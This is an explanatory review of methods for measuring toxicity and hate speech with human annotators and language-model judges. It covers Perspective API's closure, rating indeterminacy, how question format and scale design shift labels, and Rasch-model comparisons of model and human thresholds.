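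Perspective was still running in early December 2026 but will stay active only until 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and it won't help users move to a replacement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, discuss what the closure means for researchers, who have used Perspective as a measuring tool in studies of online discussion and tests of language models. Once it closes, they won't be able to score new texts on the scale that earlier studies used.

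Many websites will probably turn to general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a user who had seen the notice suggested using one, and an earlier reply recommended a feature of Discourse's AI plugin because it can be adapted to each community. Perspective always returned a probability, but a language model's output depends on the prompt, so each website will have to decide whether to request a severity rating, a prediction of readers' reactions, or a yes or no.

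### When both answers seem reasonable

An annotator could defend both answers to "You people never learn", and neither thresholds nor severity explains why. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes two reasons why a question may have no single correct answer. The question may be ambiguous, because the annotator lacks the context to know what the speaker meant, or vague, because nobody has properly defined a concept such as "stereotype". More context or a tighter definition would help but would seldom settle every case.

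*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects tests of models against human labels. Most such tests use forced choice, where raters must pick exactly one option even if several seem reasonable. The alternative is to let raters select every option they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are "yes" alone, "no" alone, and both.

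An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes the link between the two kinds of answer with a short equation:

*O* = *F*θ

Here θ (theta) lists the share of raters who hold each response set for a given text, and *O* lists the share who pick each option when they have to choose. *F* is a table of probabilities that turns one into the other. It has a column for each response set and a row for each option, and each entry gives the chance that a rater with that response set picks that option. People who accept only "yes" always say "yes", and people who accept only "no" always say "no". The only unknown is what torn people do. If they say "yes" with probability *f*, the equation becomes

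*O*(yes) = θ(only yes) + *f* × θ(both)

*O*(no) = θ(only no) + (1 − *f*) × θ(both).

Suppose 40 per cent of raters accept only "yes, it's toxic" for a comment and 60 per cent accept both answers. If the torn raters always say "no" because they prefer not to accuse anyone, *f* is 0 and forced choice gives 0.4 + 0 × 0.6, or 40 per cent "yes". Now suppose a model asked the same question many times also selects only "yes" in 40 per cent of its answers and both options in the other 60 per cent. If it always answers "yes" in those other cases, as the cautious choice, *f* is 1 and forced choice gives 0.4 + 1 × 0.6, or 100 per cent "yes".

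The people and the model hold identical views, but the test would count a disagreement because the people's hard label is "no" and the model's is "yes". Soft labels don't help, since they are 40 per cent "yes" for the people and 100 per cent for the model. The human hard label is also odd, because every rater thought "yes" was reasonable and 40 per cent thought "no" was not.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose 40 per cent of people accept only "yes" and 60 per cent accept only "no". A model that always accepts both answers, and says "yes" 40 per cent of the time, would match their soft label perfectly, even though none of them accepts both.

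### Why more annotators don't solve it

Li and colleagues objected to soft labels on the grounds that five votes are too few to estimate a share. Recruiting more annotators would address that problem, but not this one. The following groups all give 40 per cent "yes" under forced choice.

| Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Torn raters who say "yes" | Forced choice: "yes" | Consider "yes" reasonable |
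|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

A thousand annotators would make the 40 per cent estimate more precise but would not show which row is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that every possible response set has its own option. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of views fit the same votes.

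The proof suggests an easy remedy, which is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable. Without that instruction, some people will use "maybe" for a moderately offensive post and others for one they don't understand, and the new option will mix up severity and doubt just as the old ones did.

For datasets that already exist, the missing quantity is the share of people who said "no" but would also have accepted "yes". Guerdan and colleagues call it β (beta). Anyone who said "yes" evidently considers "yes" reasonable, so

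share who consider "yes" reasonable = *O*(yes) + β × *O*(no).

Even a small β can change a comment's label. In Civil Comments, a comment counts as toxic if its score is at least 0.5, so a comment that 40 per cent of annotators call toxic is labelled non-toxic. If β is 0.3, the share of annotators who consider "toxic" a reasonable description is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58, which is above the cut-off. For this comment, any β of at least one in six would be enough to change the label.

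The equation rests on the strong assumption that everyone who is torn about a given text has the same probability of saying "yes". In practice, a worried parent and a free-speech campaigner may settle their doubts in opposite ways. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may not fit this assumption. Their fuller model also allows for careless answers by adding a second table, *E*, of the probabilities that people overlook an option they would accept on reflection or tick one they wouldn't.

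### How forced choice can favour the wrong model

Guerdan and colleagues then tested whether this matters when choosing a model. They had nine commercial language models do 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. The toxicity ratings came from Civil Comments. Each model answered every question ten times as a forced choice and ten times with a response set, to show how it chose when more than one answer seemed reasonable. This behavior varied widely between models and between tasks.

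The researchers could not make such a comparison for people, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They therefore simulated people's response sets, calculating what these would have been for a range of β values based on those measured in the models.

The researchers judged each model by how well it would do two jobs. In content filtering, a model decides which texts to suppress, and its score is the share of decisions that match people's. In prevalence estimation, a model estimates what proportion of texts are toxic, and its score depends on how far its estimate is from the proportion based on human ratings. Both jobs need a cut-off, such as counting a text as toxic if at least half of the raters consider that label reasonable. They then picked the best model according to each of the usual agreement measures, including raw agreement, kappa and alpha, and checked how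 well it did the two jobs.

Models chosen on forced-choice scores performed up to 31 per cent worse than models chosen on response sets. In an example that accompanies Guerdan's published code, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice. The measure that worked best takes the difference, for each option, between the share of people who accept it and the share of the model's answers that accept it, then squares these differences and adds them up. For the comment on which people and model held identical views, this gives 0, while the same calculation on their forced choices gives 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72.

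The 31 per cent loss is the largest they found, not a typical one, and it depends on simulated people. Nobody measured how often the Civil Comments annotators were unsure which label to give, or which one they then chose. If people and models resolve unclear cases in the same way, forced-choice labels may well lead to the right choice of model. The experiments show that the usual scores can lead to a bad choice under plausible conditions, but not how often this happens with offensive posts. The models tested are also out of date, though the algebra would apply equally to newer ones.

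Researchers can find out which case they are in without relabelling a whole dataset. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to rate about 100 texts in both formats, which is enough to estimate how raters choose when they are torn. In their simulations, models picked with this estimate did almost as well as models picked with complete response sets. If that isn't possible, they recommend comparing soft labels instead of hard ones. Soft labels preserve the split in the votes, though not the response sets.

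### The case for yes or no

Binary labels are useful because a moderator must eventually keep a post or remove it, and a platform needs to know whether a model would make the same decision as its staff. A yes-or-no question about a written rule tests this directly. Guerdan and colleagues' method also ends in a yes or no, since both of the jobs they tested apply a cut-off to the response sets.

Yes-or-no questions are also quick to answer, so a fixed budget covers more posts or more raters. Extra raters can recover some of what each answer leaves out, because people with different thresholds will disagree about a moderately severe post and agree about an extreme one. A clear yes-or-no rule avoids a weakness of graded scales, which is that one person's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, so a higher number doesn't always mean a harsher judgement.

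It is less clear whether raters find it easier to make a forced choice than to give a response set. In the preprint, Guerdan and colleagues expected response sets to take more thought and therefore cost more. But raters may find a yes-or-no question easier if they can tick both boxes, according to the notes to Guerdan's code, because they no longer have to agonise over a choice. Long lists of options may take more time. The point needs more research, according to the same notes.

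The argument from decisions is strongest when a single platform collects labels to enforce a single rule, and weaker for public datasets, which other people reuse for years with different rules in mind. A platform can turn severity ratings into yes or no at whatever level suits its policy, and change that level later without hiring anyone, but it can't recover severity ratings from yes-or-no labels. If Ana had labelled the five comments and a platform wanted to remove only the worst, it couldn't tell from her labels which of the three she marked "yes" to remove.

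## How the form of the question changes a model's answers

A platform that collects severity ratings can move its cut-off later, but the result is only trustworthy if a different question format or scale would have produced similar ratings. Survey researchers have known for decades that changing a question's wording or layout changes people's answers. It also changes models' answers, though not always in the same direction.

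### How layout changes people's answers

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, measured the effect for hate and offence. They recruited 917 people in the United States to relabel 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection, including many that the original workers had disagreed on. Everyone read the same definitions, which allowed a tweet to be both hateful and offensive. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the form, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

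| Version of the form | Labelled hateful | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate then offence | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence then hate | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate, then all again for offence | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offence, then all again for hate | 31.8% | 59.0% |

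The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Some people may have ticked one box and moved on, and an empty box counts as a "no". Seeing the two labels side by side may also have led people to distinguish between them more sharply. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They suspect that most projects use the single screen because it takes the fewest clicks.

Agreement (alpha) between the majority labels from different versions was 0.48 to 0.60 for hate and 0.63 to 0.74 for offence. Different people filled in each version, with only three votes per tweet, so much of the disagreement would have occurred even if the forms had been identical. The differences in the table are better evidence of an effect, because random assignment made the groups comparable. The form also affected classifiers slightly. BERT models trained on the single-screen answers had a balanced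 accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 0.77 for offence, compared with 0.79 or 0.80 for the other versions.

### The same tweets, labelled by models

Three years later, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. They kept the definitions fixed and varied whether the prompt asked about hate and offence together or separately, whether it contained one tweet or six, and whether it also asked how confident the model was. This gave 12 designs, any of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

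Repeating the same prompt design gave nearly the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Changing the design lowered the median to 0.76 for the same model and tweets. A researcher who only repeated one prompt would therefore find the labels very stable and miss how much they depended on the prompt.

The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent across the combinations of model and design. Much of that range came from the choice of model: GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 39.8 per cent. For a sample of 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points. Reiter and colleagues calculate that it grows to 17.7 points when it includes uncertainty from the choice of model and design.

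Models were also more sensitive to design than people. The standard deviation of the share labelled hateful was 5.1 points for models across the six designs that didn't ask for confidence, and 2.7 points for people across Kern and colleagues' five forms. For offence, the figures were 4.6 and 3.3. The designs were not the same for people and models, so the comparison is only rough.

The effect of a given change was hard to predict. Putting six tweets in one prompt cut costs by about three-quarters. This batching lowered the share of tweets that Llama 3.1 8B labelled offensive by 20 percentage points but hardly affected GPT-5.4. It raised the share labelled hateful in three models and lowered it in four. GPT-5.4 was the steadiest of the seven models overall, but its label still changed between designs for about one tweet in seven.

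Asking about hate and offence together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the question about offence came first. Reiter and colleagues conclude that trying out a form on people can't show how a model will respond to it. That is probably right, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could leave a box empty on the single screen, whereas the models had to write an answer for each label. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the forms rather than from a difference between people and models.

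### Yes or no compared with a graded scale

Reiter and colleagues asked for a category in every design. A more basic choice is whether to ask for a category or a rating. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared the two in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, using five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They asked the models to answer as survey respondents with particular backgrounds would, using 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option".

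The models supported 74.5 per cent of the statements when they rated their support from 0 to 10 and ratings above the midpoint counted as support. They supported 60.7 per cent when they had to answer yes or no. The drop wasn't due only to the word "no", because support was also lower when the models answered with a 1 or a 0, at 65.7 per cent when 1 meant support and 58.7 per cent when 0 did.

One possible explanation is that the researchers set the cut-off at the midpoint and the models applied a higher one. Someone who rates a proposal 6 out of 10, for example, may still answer "no" when asked whether they support it, because they take "support" to mean more than mild approval.

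Lu and colleagues' other task shows that more than one factor was involved. The models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative, and the researchers varied how the models could answer.

| How the models answered | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6, with 4 or more counted as positive | 39.9% |
| The letters K and L, with each standing for "positive" half the time | 24.6% |
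| "Is this headline positive?" (yes = positive) | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" (no = positive) | 59.3% |

The share of headlines judged positive was 17 points lower than in the ratings when "no" meant negative, and 19 points higher when "no" meant positive. Lu and colleagues describe this as a preference for "no", in addition to a tendency towards negative judgements that also appeared with the neutral letters.

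Some of those answers may have been sensible, because many headlines are neutral and a reader could reasonably say "no" to both questions. The models said "yes" to "positive" for 23 per cent of headlines and "yes" to "negative" for 41 per cent, which leaves 36 per cent unaccounted for. In the prompt, "no" meant the opposite judgement, so a neutral headline counted as negative under one wording and positive under the other.

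Survey respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers call this acquiescence bias, and one estimate puts the effect at around 10 per cent. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for the same bias, using questions about legal texts. In the neutral version, a model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". In other versions, it had to say whether a clause was valid, whether it agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed.

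On the 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 37 per cent of the time in the neutral version but gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63 per cent of the time in the yes-or-no version. The other four models shifted the same way. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern. The shift often corrected more wrong answers than it introduced.

Braun concludes that models favour "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, but the published counts don't support this well for cases where "no" expresses agreement. If a model is asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid, "no" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o had chosen valid 2,129 times in the neutral version, so consistent answers would have included 2,129 noes. It gave 1,476. Braun counts this as an increase by comparing it with the 1,265 times GPT-4o had chosen invalid. All five models answered "no"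 less often than they would have if their answers were consistent. A tendency to reject the statement, whether by answering "yes" or "no", fits the counts better than a preference for "no", although the double negative may simply have confused the models.

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Braun tested toxicity, so applying their results to it is an inference. If models tend to reject whatever statement they are given, they will flag fewer comments when asked "Is this comment toxic?" than when asked for a severity rating with a cut-off in the middle, and they will flag more when asked "Is this comment acceptable?" This tendency would affect borderline comments most, as it probably did neutral headlines. But other influences can be stronger. In Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok study, GPT-5.2 answered yes-or-no questions and still flagged many comments that people had not. The models that Lu and colleagues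 and Braun tested date from early 2025 or before, and a researcher with a newer model can check whether it has this tendency by asking both questions about the same comments.

### The numbers on the scale

Asking for a rating avoids the choice between "yes" and "no", but the researcher then has to pick a scale. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) tested 16 prompts on four tasks, including toxicity, and found that asking for numbers instead of labels made most models less accurate and less likely to follow the instructions. Those models, such as Google's PaLM 2, are long out of date. Current models nearly always return a number, but it may not mean the same thing on every scale.

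In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested 16 rating scales on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and either was centred on zero (such as −5 to 5) or had no negative numbers (such as 0 to 10). The models rated the toxicity of 5,000 comments from Civil Comments, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from the news.

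To compare scales, Jo and colleagues converted each rating *r* to a position between 0 and 1, where *a* is the lowest number on the scale and *b* the highest:

*z* = (*r* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a −1 on a scale from −5 to 5 both became 0.4. They then divided the range into thirds, which for toxicity meant not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic, and compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

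Averaged over all three tasks, changing one feature of the scale moved a text's position by about 0.10 and put about 20 per cent of texts into a different third. Toxicity was the most sensitive task. Between 29 and 40 per cent of comments switched category, depending on which feature changed, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of the political sentences and 8 to 10 per cent of the film reviews. Some comments would have switched without any change of scale, because models' answers vary a little between runs, but Reiter and colleagues' repeat runs suggest that this accounts for only a small part of the effect.

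Negative numbers caused the most trouble for toxicity ratings. On scales that allowed decimals, the models rated 47 to 52 per cent of comments extremely toxic when the scale was centred on zero, but 12 to 22 per cent when it had no negative numbers. Jo and colleagues think the models treated zero as "not toxic", even though the prompt told them to give harmless comments the lowest number. Zero fits naturally in the middle of a scale for sentiment or political leaning, which have two opposite ends and a neutral point between them, but toxicity only runs from none to a lot.

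A model that treats zero as harmless uses only the top half of a scale from −5 to 5. Suppose it rates a comment 40 per cent of the way from harmless to the worst imaginable. On a scale from 0 to 10 its answer is 4, which converts to 0.4, or moderately toxic. On the scale from −5 to 5 its answer is 2, which converts to 0.7, or extremely toxic. A harmless comment gets 0 on both scales, but on the second that converts to 0.5, or moderately toxic.

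Civil Comments scores are shares of votes rather than ratings of severity, so a researcher who compared only the totals could easily pick the wrong scale. The human labels put 43 per cent of the comments in the top third, which is closer to the results from the scales centred on zero. The difference between vote shares and severity ratings may also explain why the models' toxicity ratings correlated with the human labels at only 0.24 to 0.38, whatever the scale. For film reviews, where the human labels were average ratings, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.95.

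Neither a scoring rubric nor longer reasoning made the models much less sensitive to the scale. The rubric had them score insults, threats, profanity, attacks on identity, and hate and harassment separately before giving an overall rating. On average, it left their sensitivity almost unchanged. Having three of the models reason for longer reduced the share of texts that changed category when negative numbers were added to or removed from the scale, but only by 2.6 points.

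### Small average errors and large individual ones

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They had the model Grok 4.1 write sentences of varying toxicity, left out the worst to protect the annotators, and had 15 people rate each of 600 sentences from 1 to 7. They set aside 79 of these as a source of examples for the prompts and used the other 521 to test 120 judge designs. The designs combined ten models, three prompt lengths and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), and every rating was converted to the 1-to-7 scale.

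The average toxicity judge deviated from the human mean by only 0.16 points, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff call most of their judges reliable. The exception was the scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they too treated zero as neutral. This error is much smaller than Jo and colleagues' results might lead one to expect, which suggests that most answers used the negative numbers as intended.

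The figure of 0.16 understates the errors because ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. For each judge, Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the differences between its ratings and people's across all the sentences. When they ignored the direction of each error, the average difference per sentence was 0.61 points, almost four times as large. Four invented comments illustrate how errors can cancel out, on a platform that removes any comment rated 4 or more.

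| Comment | People's mean rating | Model's rating | Error | People's decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 3.3 | +0.5 | Keep | Keep |
| B | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.7 | Keep | Remove |
| C | 4.4 | 3.7 | −0.7 | Remove | Keep |
| D | 5.3 | 4.8 | −0.5 | Remove | Remove |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | | |

The model has no overall bias and removes as many comments as people would, but it makes the wrong decision on half the comments. A researcher could use it to measure a forum's average toxicity, but the people who wrote comments B and C would have reason to complain.

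The two studies are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. The scale from 1 to 7 spans six points, so an error of 0.61 is about 0.10 of its length, the same as the average shift Jo and colleagues found between scales. The match is partly luck, because Jo and colleagues compared a model's answers on different scales across all three tasks, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared models with people on toxicity alone. But differences of this size can move many borderline texts across a cut-off even when they don't show up in an average.

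The texts and human labels also differed. Sentences written to order at set levels of toxicity are probably easier to rate than real comments, which may depend on a conversation the model can't see. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also asked people and models the same question, how toxic a sentence is, so their scores could match, whereas a severity rating can't be expected to match a share of votes. Perspective rated the sentences 0.82 points too low on average, but that comparison is not entirely fair because Perspective predicts a share of votes.

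Longer prompts helped in this experiment, although Jo and colleagues' rubric had not. The longest prompt, which explained the points on the scale and gave examples with their scores, lowered the average error per sentence from 0.68 to 0.50. Telling a model which number goes with which kind of sentence may help more than listing the components of toxicity. Much of the improvement in overall bias came from correcting the misreading of the scale from −3 to 3. Excluding that scale, longer prompts reduced the bias only from 0.14 to 0.11.

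In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ratings on three scales that start at zero: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. One of their six tasks was rating statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written remarks about minority groups. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than another. The intraclass correlation between a model's toxicity ratings on the three scales was about 0.95, so changing the top number made little difference when zero always meant "none" and decimals were allowed.

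The paper recommends 0 to 5 because models' ratings were closest to people's on that scale over all six tasks. The evidence for using it to rate toxicity is weak. Agreement between the models' average rating and people's was 0.86 on that scale and 0.83 on the other two, based on 25 statements and 12 graduate students. Replacing a few of the statements could have changed how the scales ranked. Even on the best scale, the models' average rating of a statement differed from people's by 13 per cent of the scale's length.

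### Testing a result with a second design

For toxicity, the safest choice on this evidence is a scale that starts at zero, with its points defined. It doesn't matter much whether the top is 5, 10 or 100. Reiter and colleagues recommend labelling the same texts under at least two reasonable designs before reporting how common hate or offence is, and trying more designs if the study depends on that figure.

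Averaging several models also helps. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three cut the overall bias of toxicity ratings by 35 per cent. Averaging also avoids having to pick a single best model, which is difficult because the ranking depends on the prompt and scale. Six models came first under at least one of the study's 12 combinations, and GLM-5.3 came first in four and ninth in two. But averaging can't remove an error that the models share, such as reading zero as harmless.

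Asking a model how confident it is seems an easier way to find unstable labels, and it works better than Reiter and colleagues' summary suggests. When one tweet's label changed between designs and another's did not, the probability that GPT-5.4 had given the first a lower confidence was about 0.93. For Llama 3.1 8B it was around 0.7. Confidence scores can therefore help a researcher choose which tweets to check by hand, but they are a poor guide to whether people would agree. They also depend on the design. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered the models' average confidence in their offence labels by 6.6 points. Asking for confidence also affected the labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

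Studies that compare groups or periods are partly protected, because a design that inflates every figure equally doesn't change the differences between them. But the differences do change if the design affects some texts more than others. For example, if a model flags more slang when it reads six posts at a time, a forum whose members use a lot of slang would appear to become more toxic relative to other forums when the researcher switched to six-post prompts.

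## Measuring severity with several questions

Even a rating from 0 to 10 depends on both the severity of the comment and the rater's scoring habits. To separate the two, researchers can ask several narrower questions about each comment and give raters overlapping sets of comments, so that they can compare the raters' habits. Educational testers use the same approach when different examiners mark different essays.

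### Ten questions about each comment

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* when they built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, on which none of Omar and colleagues' 11 models passed under the default prompt. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. In August and September 2019, 11,143 people in the United States labelled them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The comments are in English and 4 to 600 characters long, according to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which reuses the corpus.

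Kennedy and colleagues wanted to place each comment on a spectrum instead of sorting it into hate or not hate. They described eight levels in advance. Supportive remarks about a group are at −2, counterspeech, which answers hate speech, is at −1, and neutral comments are at 0. Levels 1 to 5 are bias, hostility, dehumanisation, calls for violence and support for genocide.

Annotators identified the group a comment was about and then answered ten questions. Nine of these had five possible answers each. They covered the comment's sentiment and whether it respected, insulted, humiliated or dehumanised the group. They also covered whether the comment ranked the group as inferior or superior, attacked or defended it, called for violence against it, and called for the killing of large numbers of its members. The tenth was whether the comment contained hate speech, which annotators could answer with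 yes, no or unclear.

Kennedy and colleagues estimated how hateful each comment was and whether it mentioned a group, then oversampled comments that were likely to be supportive or hateful. Hakimi and colleagues also didn't sample purely at random.

Annotators took a median of 49 minutes to answer the ten questions for 26 comments, and earned $7. Pay alone came to about $78,000, or $1.56 per comment, compared with 8 cents in the TikTok study, where most comments had a single annotator.

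Some researchers use only the tenth question. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) takes the most common answer to it as the human label for 3,000 of the comments, but on 379 of them, about one in eight, two or more answers tied for most common. Each comment in that sample had only 2.4 votes on average, so ties were to be expected. Answers to the other nine questions could have helped to separate the tied comments.

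### Separating the comment from the rater

To turn the answers into one score per comment, Kennedy and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model. The "facets" are the comment, the question and the rater, and the model gives each of them a number on the same scale. It describes how likely a rater is to choose one answer, such as "agree", over the next less hateful one, such as "neither agree nor disagree":

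log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- *p*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives answer *k*, and *p*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next less hateful answer. Their ratio is the odds.
- θ (theta) is the severity of the comment.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the question. It is higher for genocide than for insult, because a comment must be much worse before people agree that it calls for mass killing.
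- α (alpha) is the rater's threshold. The higher it is, the less readily the rater gives hateful answers. It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.
- τₖ (tau) is the height of the particular step, such as the one from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Suppose a question has two answers, with δ = 0.5 and τ = 0, and a comment has a severity of θ = 1. For a rater with α = 0, the log odds are 1 − 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5. The odds are e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, so this rater picks the more hateful answer with probability 1.65 / 2.65 = 0.62. A rater with a lower threshold, α = −1, has log odds of 1.5 and picks it with probability 0.82.

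But a rater with α = 0 would also reach 0.82 on a worse comment, with θ = 2, so we can't tell from one answer whether the comment is severe or the rater's threshold is low. Kennedy and colleagues solved this by linking the raters through shared comments. Four people rated each ordinary comment, and each person's 26 comments included six from a common reference set of 70. If someone rates the reference comments as more hateful than other people do, the model estimates a lower threshold for that person and discounts their other answers accordingly.

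With this method, two raters with very different thresholds are expected to answer differently, so a low kappa between them isn't a fault in the data. Rather than requiring agreement, Kennedy and colleagues checked whether each rater used the questions consistently, and removed those whose answers suggested poor-quality work. The method suits people like Ana and Ben, who differ only in their thresholds. It works less well for someone with a coherent but unusual ranking, whom the model may classify as careless.

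The scores had a reliability of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to distinguish five or six levels of severity, somewhat fewer than the eight originally planned. Kennedy and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to predict the ten answers from a comment's text and converted its predictions into scores. These scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, compared with 0.66 for Jigsaw's score, which predicts toxicity rather than hatefulness.

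A single spectrum also misses some distinctions. In *When Words Wear Masks*, Singhal and Joshi (2026) object that existing approaches treat hate speech as uniform, and set out to detect both malicious intent and hostile impact. The corpus's ten questions don't include a separate one about the writer's intent, so a clumsy remark and a calculated one can get the same score.

### Models on the human scale

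Researchers can use the corpus to test whether models misjudge how severe comments are or just flag them at a lower level of severity, which precision and kappa couldn't distinguish in the TikTok study. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) put the ten questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The models labelled 5,990 comments once each.

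Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the models' answers alone. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. Spearman's correlation compares only rankings, not the size of the gaps between scores. Because the human scores aren't perfectly reliable, even a flawless measure of severity would correlate with them at only about 0.97.

Two features of the test make a score of 0.916 easier to reach. The corpus runs from friendly remarks to calls for genocide, which are easy to rank, and a set of borderline comments would probably have given a lower score. The score also pools nine models, so an individual model may do worse. Still, the models' idea of which comments are worse clearly isn't wildly different from people's.

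Sachdeva and Boudol then compared thresholds by estimating α for each model while keeping the human values for comments and questions fixed. They used the 70 reference comments, each of which more than 200 people had rated. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person.

The gap varied widely between models. On a scale where the middle of the human range is roughly zero, GPT-5.4 was at −0.18, Claude Opus 4.6 at −0.49 and GPT-OSS 120B at −0.76, while Llama 3.3 70B was below −1. When a typical person is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, GPT-5.4 would choose the one indicating more hate about 54 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS 120B about 68 per cent.

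A model at −0.18 would look like an ordinary human rater, since half of all people are also below the median. The prompt may account for part of the gap, because it introduced the model as "a tool for identifying and characterizing hate speech". Sachdeva and Boudol acknowledge that other prompts could change the estimates. The people gave their answers in 2019, so a model trained on more recent text may also reflect norms that have changed since then.

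A low threshold would help explain why GPT-5.2 flagged so many TikTok comments that people hadn't. The evidence is not conclusive, because those comments were in German and the annotators answered different questions.

More capable models tended to have higher thresholds, which put them closer to people. Across 33 models, α had a correlation of 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, so the index accounts for about a quarter of the variation in α. Models from the same company often had very different thresholds. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that newer training methods, more reasoning or better judgement of nuance could explain the trend. The strongest models available now came out after the study, and the correlation is too weak to predict their individual thresholds.

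### Quick to say "hate", slow to say "genocide"

A single threshold per model assumes that a model which flags insults readily flags everything else just as readily. Sachdeva and Boudol checked this by adding a correction, μ (mu), for each combination of model and question:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − μ

If μ is zero, the model answers that question as its overall threshold predicts. A negative μ means the model chooses answers that rate content as hateful more readily than predicted, and a positive μ means it does so less readily.

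μ was negative for all nine models on the overall hate speech question, but mostly positive for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Of the 90 corrections, 30 were statistically significant at *p* < 0.1, the lenient threshold Sachdeva and Boudol use. Luck alone would produce about nine significant results at that threshold, but a joint test of all 90 corrections found that luck is very unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

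Two comments illustrate the difference. In one, the commenter swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. Sixty-five per cent of people rated it as dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. The other described violent acts against disabled people. About 88 per cent of both people and models rated it as a call for violence, but 75 per cent of people also rated it as a call for mass killing, compared with only one model.

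Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that models read the most severe questions more literally than people do. On these two comments, the models' reading may also be better. The questionnaire gives comparison with an animal as an example of dehumanisation, and telling someone to learn a language isn't close to that. People seem to use the severe questions partly to express how bad they find a comment. Kennedy and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since people's answers on violence and genocide were very closely correlated (0.93).

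The models applied the overall hate speech label more loosely. In the largest disagreements that Sachdeva and Boudol read, models tended to call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appeared near a mention of a protected group. They suspect that safety training is responsible but didn't test this. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2025), in *What the #?*!*, found a similar problem in industrial and academic hate speech detectors, which gave texts higher scores merely for mentioning certain groups. The detectors also often confused hatefulness with negative emotion, so they could label an angry post condemning hate as hateful.

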